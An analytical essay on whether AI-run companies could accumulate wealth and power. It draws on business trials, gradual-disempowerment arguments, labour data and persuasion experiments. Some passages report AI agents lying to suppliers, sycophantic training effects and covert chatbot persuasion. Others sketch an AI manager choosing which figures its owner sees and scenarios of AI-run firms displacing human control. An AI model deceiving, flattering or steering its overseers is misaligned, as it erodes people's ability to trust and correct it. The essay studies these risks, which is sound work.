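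Large companies have more people to catch mistakes, so an agent wouldn't have to be perfect. But if people routinely catch its mistakes, they are still managing the company. For AI systems to run the economy, people would have to stop doing this, and agents have had the least success in the trials where nobody could step in.

These results could soon be out of date because the models are improving quickly. Claudius went from losses to regular profits within a year, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2 by December. Andon Labs expects both the shop and the café to become profitable eventually. A convincing test would put agents in charge of some branches of an established chain for a year or two and leave human managers in the others. So far, Andon Labs has kept Luna in charge of the gift shop mainly because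 it learns from Luna's failures, and an owner who only wanted a profit would probably have removed Luna by now.

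## Would AI-run companies take a growing share of the economy?

AI-run companies would take a growing share of the economy only if they grew faster than companies run by people, or if existing companies handed their management to AI agents. Neither seems to be happening enough to show up in economic statistics. The trials in shops and cafés lost money, so the argument that AI-run companies would gain share is about a future in which agents can run a business about as well as people can. Competition might then push companies to remove people from their decisions, even if hardly anyone wanted that.

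### Why other companies might have to follow

Suppose Ana approves every delivery quote herself, which takes two hours, while a rival's AI agent answers in a minute. Customers with urgent parcels choose the rival. Ana may think it reckless to let software sign contracts unchecked, but she will lose those customers unless she does the same. Her rival might also prefer to check contracts, but once Ana has stopped checking hers, the rival would lose urgent customers by doing so.

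*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the whole economy, and argues that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might become unable to compete at all. A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage rules for people but not for software. If everyone expects AI to take over a kind of work, fewer people will train for it, which leaves companies with fewer people to hire.

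Kulveit and colleagues think this would matter. In their view, the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working, and companies compete to make what they want to buy. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers.

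The paper describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, the severe one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about how this could happen. Companies buy software to help managers, and the managers find it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with robotic factories, until together they need nothing from any other company. Critch calls this network a "production web". Its goods are so cheap that consumers are delighted and regulators can't show that anyone has been harmed.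 The companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch argues that shutting down one company or fixing one AI system wouldn't prevent the outcome, because competition would reward whatever replaced it.

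The story gives a better explanation of why people might hand over decisions than of why the companies would then harm them. A company that served its shareholders would have no reason to use up their drinking water. Critch fills this gap by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque and result from how developers trained the software. The harm therefore requires both competition and AI managers whose goals differ from those of the companies' owners.

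An AI-run company's competitive advantage might also be smaller than it first appears, because its rivals would probably use AI too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. An AI-run company's only advantage over such a team would be whatever it gained by removing the remaining people.

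Suppose a house costs $400,000 to build, including $20,000 for management. An AI agent that managed the project for free would cut the total cost by 5%. If a rival's human managers had already used AI to halve the cost of management, the AI-run company's advantage would be only $10,000. A builder who waits months for a permit also loses little by waiting another day for a signature. Removing human approval would be worth much more in businesses where minutes matter, such as trading or online advertising, so the pressure to remove it would probably appear there first.

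### How long would it take to reach half?

Suppose AI-run companies initially control a share *s* of all wealth, and their wealth grows at a continuous annual rate that exceeds everyone else's by a constant *g*. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at *s*/(1 − *s*) and grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) over *t* years. The companies control half of all wealth when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln((1 − *s*)/*s*)/*g* years.

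If AI-run companies start with 0.1% of the economy, the ratio of their share to the rest is 1 to 999, and the natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9. If they grow 10 percentage points a year faster than other companies, they would reach half the economy in 6.9/0.10, or about 69 years.

| Growth gap | Years to reach 1% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 77 | 157 | 230 |
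| 10 points | 23 | 47 | 69 |
| 30 points | 8 | 16 | 23 |

With a 10-point gap, the companies take 47 years to reach a tenth of all wealth but only another 22 to reach half. They would look unimportant for most of that time, but governments would also have decades to respond.

A starting share of 0.1% is generous. The world's wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so 0.1% would be $500 billion. Andon Labs' gift shop, by comparison, had $60,000 left in September. If all AI-run companies together had $50 million, they would need about 161 years to reach half of the world's wealth with a 10-point gap, or 54 years with a 30-point gap. Successful small companies often grow by much more than 30% a year, so the early stage could be quick. Keeping up a 30-point gap would be much harder once the companies controlled trillions of dollars and had already made the best investments.

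Existing companies could also become AI-run, without growing, if their owners and directors stopped overruling the software. If companies with a fifth of the world's wealth did this within a decade, the AI-run share would reach 20% far sooner than in the table. This seems more plausible than growth from a few gift shops, and these companies would already have human shareholders.

### Managing wealth and owning it

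In the table, AI-run companies keep everything they earn. Suppose they earn 15% a year on their assets while other wealth grows at 5%. If they keep it all, their assets grow 10 points faster than other wealth, and they hold half of all wealth after 69 years. If they pay half of their earnings to human owners, their assets grow at 7.5% a year, which is 2.5 points faster, and reaching half takes 276 years. If they pay out 10% of their assets each year, they grow at 5%, the same rate as other wealth, and their share never rises. If the owners saved those payments, human wealth would grow faster than 5%.

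Even the money the companies keep belongs to their owners. If an AI agent turned Ana's $15,000 company into a $15 million one without paying her anything, Ana would own a $15 million company, which she could sell. The table therefore shows how much wealth AI agents would manage. Fund managers such as BlackRock already manage trillions of dollars that belong to other people. Only a company with no human owner, such as Bayern's memberless LLC, would take its wealth out of human ownership.

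The researcher Tom Davidson's criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* depends on this distinction. He accepts that people might no longer earn wages, but argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income will go to the people who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Competition may force Ana to let her agents make money without supervision, but she doesn't have to give it to them. If AI systems did earn wages, they could multiply until those wages barely covered the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%.

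Davidson therefore expects wealth to become extremely concentrated among people, which would do little for anyone who doesn't own shares. According to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, the richest 10% of American households hold about 90% of equities and mutual funds, and the bottom half hold about 1%.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning something on paper may not give people much control over it. For example, Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and bloodshed, which sounds more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

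Kulveit also noted that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings can survive by working, but a pensioner who loses their pension may not be able to. People living entirely on investments would be in the pensioner's position. This is a good reason to worry about a world without wages, even if people own every company in it.

Investors would also have to own the right assets. When industry overtook farming in Britain, landowners started with much of the country's capital, but many fell behind the new factory owners. Kulveit's co-author pointed out that most Americans at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Another commenter answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules mostly shift wealth from some people to others.

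The weak form of the second link requires only that owners don't intervene. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that investors may get the best returns by pooling their money and giving a few human or AI agents as much power as possible over it. People could then make very few of the decisions even though they owned nearly everything. *How to Count AIs* points out that they would still have a reason to step in if they noticed an agent spending their money on its own goals. But a person with a small stake in thousands of companies might not notice, and couldn't do much alone.

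National and local policies in China promote companies made up of one person and AI, an arrangement that keeps the owner close to the business. In Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), the legal scholar Junhai Liu argues that using AI this way changes neither who owns the company nor who is liable for its conduct.

### What economics predicts

A company grows only as fast as its scarcest input allows. An AI manager might win ten times as many orders for Ana's company, but it couldn't deliver them without more drones, landing sites and mechanics. Management may also be a bottleneck. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents struggle most where nobody can check the result quickly, as in law and long-term planning. Much of the work of running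 a large company is also hard to check quickly.

These bottlenecks might not be permanent. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, as computing power expands, companies automate all the "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, while people may keep some of the remaining "supplementary" work. Wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

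A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so AI systems will gain by trading with them. Suppose that in an hour, an AI system can write 100 reports or do 10 inspections, while a person can write two reports or do one inspection. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up ten reports for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only two. So if AI time is scarce, the person should do inspections.

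Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to do, but not that they earn a living wage. If an hour of the AI system's time costs $5, it can do an inspection for 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same result. David Ricardo, the economist who developed the theory, came to believe that machinery could hurt workers. As Krugman explains, Ricardo realised that technology can lower wages even as it raises GDP, if it favours capital strongly enough.

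Some people will probably pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician because the person is part of what they are buying. That would protect some wages, but an AI agent could still manage the hospital that employs the nurse.

Economists also disagree about how profitable capital would remain. In the past, machines needed workers, so adding more machines made each one less useful. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. The essay argues that full automation would remove this limit and let the rich keep getting richer, as the economist Thomas Piketty predicted.

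The disagreement depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace workers with capital when capital becomes relatively cheaper. If capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker doubles, capital's share in a standard model falls to 25% with an elasticity of 0.5 but rises to about 49% with an elasticity of 2. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below 1, which would mean that capital's share falls as capital accumulates.

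Those estimates come from economies in which machines still need people, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can do a worker's whole job, though a better one to partial automation. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, told Fortune (2026) in June that huge productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and he doubted it was near. Models have improved since then, but the recent business trials support his view that they still can't handle many real-world jobs.

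Companies also need customers. ImpactAlpha reports that in all the scenarios its contributors modelled, returns to capital eventually fell because demand weakened. In Critch's production web, automated companies avoid this problem by selling to one another. But a steel mill and a robot factory that sell to each other make nobody richer unless somebody wants their final output. Shareholders, a government, or an AI system with its own goals could provide that demand.

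Taxes could slow the growth of AI-run companies. If a government took a third of their profits and left other companies' taxes unchanged, their return would fall from 15% to 10%. That would halve their lead over other companies to 5 percentage points, and they would take 138 years instead of 69 to reach half of all wealth. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments come to depend on it for revenue and lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares such governments to oil states, but overstates the case when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both states spend heavily on their citizens, though citizens can't vote out their rulers in either country.

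### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He observes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise against it and change its course, as they have with earlier technologies. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the conflict itself could be very disruptive.

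The congressional investigation of Delaware's plan is a small, early example of this kind of resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken resistance and let the companies earn still more. A co-author of the paper told Davidson that his criticism missed this interaction by considering the economy in isolation. Davidson replied that he couldn't see why the same interaction wouldn't preserve human power, since people start with the money, the votes and the audience.

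Davidson also thinks governments can wait, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops and people could use AI to help solve it. The growth table supports him if AI-run companies have to grow from almost nothing. His argument is weaker if large companies become AI-run within a few years, because reversing the change would mean finding people who still knew how to run them.

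### What the jobs data show

No statistical agency appears to measure the revenue or assets of companies that AI agents manage. The best recent figures cover employment, and they show whether AI is replacing workers but not who runs the companies. A firm could replace every junior programmer with AI while human managers still make all the decisions.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They rank occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in their whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses, and cite three earlier studies that also found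 no broad decline in exposed jobs.

Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

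Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in 2025. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates led companies to hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. But they concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that part of it predates ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They say their results describe the change but do not prove that AI caused it.

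SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, says research on AI and the labour market is still in its "first inning". The evidence so far fits AI doing some of the work of junior staff while people continue to manage. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, which includes much of what managers know.

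The fall in hiring could still affect who runs companies later. Today's junior employees would normally become the senior managers of the 2040s. If companies train too few of them, they will have a reason to appoint AI agents even if the agents are no better than the managers they used to hire.

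## How much can AI systems influence what people think and do?

In experiments, AI systems change people's political opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Most of the change disappears within a year, and a chatbot that slips its arguments into everyday conversations has very little effect. The scenario's fourth link depends on AI systems influencing people, which could happen through persuasion, advice that people come to rely on, emotional attachment, or managing people at work.

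### Persuasion in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which had instructions to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to that position than people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

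Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Salvi and Gallotti (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, with 900 people who debated either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, education, political party and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Gizmodo reports that it did no better than people without them.

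The much larger British study found that personal information added only 0.43 points on average. Using facts mattered more, as models told to use plenty of evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Changes in training also mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o built with the same computing power differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers expected ten times the computing power to add only 1.6 points.

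In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI models with unusually persuasive people, including debaters. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

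| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI models made 37 factual claims in a few minutes of text, which nobody could do in speech, so their advantage might be smaller in a spoken conversation.

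AI can also persuade people to act. In the same study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model increased it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so a system that can change people's opinions can't necessarily get them to act.

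The effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

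### Why more persuasive models are less accurate

In the 2025 study, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use plenty of facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. With that combination, the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

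The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than before. A model under pressure to keep producing claims may run out of good ones and start making false ones. In the 2026 study, participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

The errors may also be more common when chatbots argue for right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for Nature on this research.

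### Why the effect shrinks outside a survey

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* found that talking with an AI model that supported one candidate changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements usually do, in experiments on American, Canadian and Polish elections. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they had agreed to hold a conversation for pay, whereas a voter at home can close the chat or never mention politics.

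For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

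Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.49. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one, though the estimate for hidden persuasion is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. When it did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who encountered the arguments more often weren't any more persuaded.

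The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most users had heard the hidden arguments days or weeks earlier. Hidden persuasion had about three times its average effect among users whose conversations had offered an opening for it within the last day, but that was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

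Hidden persuasion also puts users off. They rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more users.

Even a small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal, with 4,950 in favour and 5,050 against. If they all use a chatbot that moves 1% of its users from against to in favour, 100 people switch and the proposal passes. But if only a third of voters use the chatbot, about 33 people switch and the proposal still fails.

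Voters would also hear from the other side, unlike the participants in these experiments. If both campaigns had equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage could then go to AI developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. An AI-run company that rented its model from a developer would also depend on that decision.

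A chatbot has its best opportunity to influence voters when they bring up an election themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Around 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

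These figures are shares of conversations, so the share of people who asked about the election could be much higher. If a typical user had 20 conversations that week and nobody asked about the election twice, about one user in ten would have asked about it. Still, only about one user in 500 would have asked for a recommendation.

### Advice that people rely on

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and another graded the rest on whether they might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's grades were within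 one step of a human's. That isn't a very strict test, because the scale has only four steps, from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. There were signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that the user had done something inconsistent with their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

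Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative, sent them, and regretted it. The researchers illustrate this regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Rare problems can still affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate of severe risk as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs. The problem may also be growing. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models or in who was giving ratings.

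The model most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with something the user already suspected, such as a conspiracy by colleagues or a government agency. This can seriously harm the user. But to gain political power, an AI system would have to push many people in the same direction, and agreeing with what each user already suspects pushes them in different directions.

People who rely on AI systems could be easier to influence. Someone who sends messages exactly as a chatbot wrote them might not notice if the chatbot began to favour a certain bank or candidate. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people reported following AI advice about their health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But people don't accept everything. The paper also describes an experiment in which participants were less likely to adopt moral advice that came with poor reasons.

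### Emotional attachment

Developers can make a chatbot more or less likely to inspire attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, even though the relationship's quality declined over the month. Attachment was strongest when the model sought a relationship only moderately. Distress at the thought of losing the chatbot rose by about two percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

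Some people become more attached to chatbots than others. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more drawn to it, became more emotionally dependent on it, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026).

There is less evidence about longer relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, and the researchers link this to spending less time with other people. But only 37% of the users answered the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot for comfort. A quarter of those who answered had stopped using chatbots, so the attachment often doesn't last.

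These studies measured how people felt about a chatbot, and didn't test whether it could use those feelings to get money or votes.

### Taking orders from AI at work

Workers may object less to low pay when an AI system sets it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a factory in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players made iron pickaxes for real money. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced. Players earned nothing for a beginner rating, 20 cents for intermediate and 50 cents for advanced.

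Human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers felt just as fairly treated and were just as motivated. The researchers think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine. When human managers gave the ratings with advice from the same AI system, workers again resented ratings below their own estimate of their skill.

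There was a limit to what workers would accept. A second AI manager paid only 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and lost motivation. The experiment lasted only about 40 minutes, and the workers couldn't talk to one another. Workers in a real factory would soon compare their pay and could complain together or leave.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors resisted a machine's authority. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026), from the University of Colorado, describes a study of ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010 and sometimes overruled the editors. They couldn't change the bot, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The bot's developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and gave editors a formal way to challenge its decisions. The editors succeeded because people were still in charge of the bot,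 whereas a company with no human owner might have no such committee to appeal to.

AI agents can also hire people. Andon Labs' agents Luna and Mona recruited staff for a shop and a café. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents pay people for errands, and its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

Few people were hired through the site at first. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 public listings on one day in February 2026. About a third had come through software channels rather than the website, though a person could have been behind any of them. The median pay was $25. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those recorded no worker as hired.

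Plenty of people were willing to do the work, and the listings drew almost 51,000 applications. Nearly every listing, including those posted through software, labelled the employer as human, so applicants couldn't tell whether they would be working for an AI agent, though many may not have cared.

### Do training and profit reward influence?

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well with that model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training the chatbot harder for high scores can make it more agreeable and less truthful. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's mistaken views sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its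 models too flattering, according to *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026).

Users seem to like some AI behaviour that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions. They were especially unlikely to object when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

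The same study then tested whether training would reinforce this behaviour. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best ones using a model trained to predict people's preferences. The chosen answers were about as likely to be harmful as the rest. In this test, training on preferences neither encouraged the behaviour much nor removed it.

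Training that directly rewards persuasion makes models more persuasive. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign or company could therefore reach that level without a leading developer's help. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to the leading models.

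Companies have a clearer profit motive to build agreeable AI companions than chatbots that secretly push political views. Flattery may keep users as customers, while the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income put off some of its users. But an AI-run company could also profit from influencing people who aren't its customers, such as suppliers. In Andon Labs' simulations, several agents lied to suppliers.

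None of these experiments found a model seeking political influence for its own purposes. Researchers told the persuasive models what to argue for, and the flattering ones mostly repeated users' own views. But an agent told to maximise an AI-run company's profits would have a reason to argue against a new safety rule that threatened them, even if it had no political ambitions.

### How far is this from control?

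An AI system would control people if it could reliably get them to act against their own wishes and keep them doing so. The experiments show much less influence than that. In the 2026 study, 48% of participants who began by opposing a position supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% across the different groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect for a 14-minute conversation, but about half of the opponents were not persuaded, and most of the average effect had disappeared ten months later.

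The experiments may be a poor guide to how much an AI system could influence the few people who are supposed to supervise it. A chatbot can't keep mentioning basic income without arousing suspicion, but Ana's AI manager would have good reason to talk to her about the company every day. It would also choose which figures to show her, and might only need to convince her that she didn't have to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about people who audit AI systems. Researchers could test this by giving business owners AI advisers, some with a hidden goal, and counting how many owners noticed the goal within a year.

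AI systems come closest to controlling people at work, where they have the employer's authority behind them. Even there, the clerk at Luna's shop ignored some of Luna's instructions, and Andon Labs could have removed Luna at any time. People mostly follow an AI manager's orders because a company pays them to, so a rich enough company could get a great deal done without changing anyone's mind.

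## How could a company's wealth become power over people?

A company has power over people when refusing it would mean losing something they need, such as a job, a home or their electricity. It also has power when it can change the laws they live under. Companies run by people already have both kinds of power, and an AI-run company could use the same legal rights from the day somebody registered it. Governments have usually managed to restrain powerful companies, but in the most extreme case it took almost a century.

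### Jobs, loans and homes

With the right licences, any company can hire people, lend money and rent out homes. How much power this gives the company depends on people's alternatives. If Ana's drone company pays a mechanic $4,000 a month and three firms nearby would pay him $3,900, she can't make him do much that he doesn't want to. If her company is the only employer in town, owns his flat and holds his car loan, he could lose his job, his home and his car after an argument with his manager.

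George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town like this near Chicago in the 1880s. After his company cut wages but not rents, its workers went on strike in 1894, and federal troops helped defeat them. In 1898, Illinois's highest court ruled that the company's charter didn't allow it to own a town, and ordered it to sell the houses. That remedy would rarely work now because, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014) notes, every American jurisdiction lets people form companies for any lawful purpose.

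An AI manager could pay much closer attention to each person than Pullman's managers could. It could read every work message, notice every late payment and adjust each tenant's rent separately, at little cost. Software can also help competitors act together. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, alleging that it helped keep rents high by pooling private data from rival landlords, whose businesses were owned and run by people.

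Employment, housing and competition laws limit what such a company could do, and American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. These laws work less well when people don't know how the company treated anyone else. For example, a tenant can't easily complain about an unfair rent if every neighbour pays a different one.

### Essential services

If regulators approve, a company can buy a power station, a port or a payment network, and its customers may have no alternative. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how AI systems could become a similar service. A few developers might control much of the world's "cognitive labor force", and could then punish a country or a rival firm by denying it access to critical applications.

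Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and notes that it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading developers. A threat to cut off a hospital's AI system is much weaker if the hospital can switch to a similar system within a week.

In an ordinary power company, employees can refuse an order to cut off a town, or tell a journalist about it. An AI agent that controlled the switches wouldn't need their help, so governments couldn't rely on staff to object. Governments can still license utilities, set their prices, restrict when they may disconnect customers, and seize a power station in an emergency. In the United States, the government would have to pay a fair price for the station, because the Constitution protects companies as well as people from having their property taken without compensation.

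### News and lawsuits

A company can own newspapers, television stations and websites. The owner of an ordinary newspaper needs journalists, who sometimes resign or go to a competitor when told what to write, but an AI-run company could fill a website without them. Hidden persuasion by chatbots has had little effect in experiments, but those experiments didn't test leaving a story out, which readers are less likely to notice. The United States limits foreign ownership of broadcasters and how many stations one company can own. Websites face no such limits, so the main protection there is competition from other news sources.

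Companies can also wear down their opponents with lawsuits, as Yampolskiy feared, and AI makes lawsuits cheaper to prepare. Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs about $400, so a company could file 1,000 cases for about $400,000 in fees. If each defendant had to pay a lawyer $10,000 to get the case dismissed, the defendants would spend $10 million in total.

But US federal courts don't let a company represent itself, so a licensed human lawyer has to sign every complaint. Judges can fine lawyers who sign baseless ones, and a lawyer who signed hundreds would risk losing the right to practise. Many states also have laws that let judges quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence critics. AI could also help the defendants by drafting their replies.

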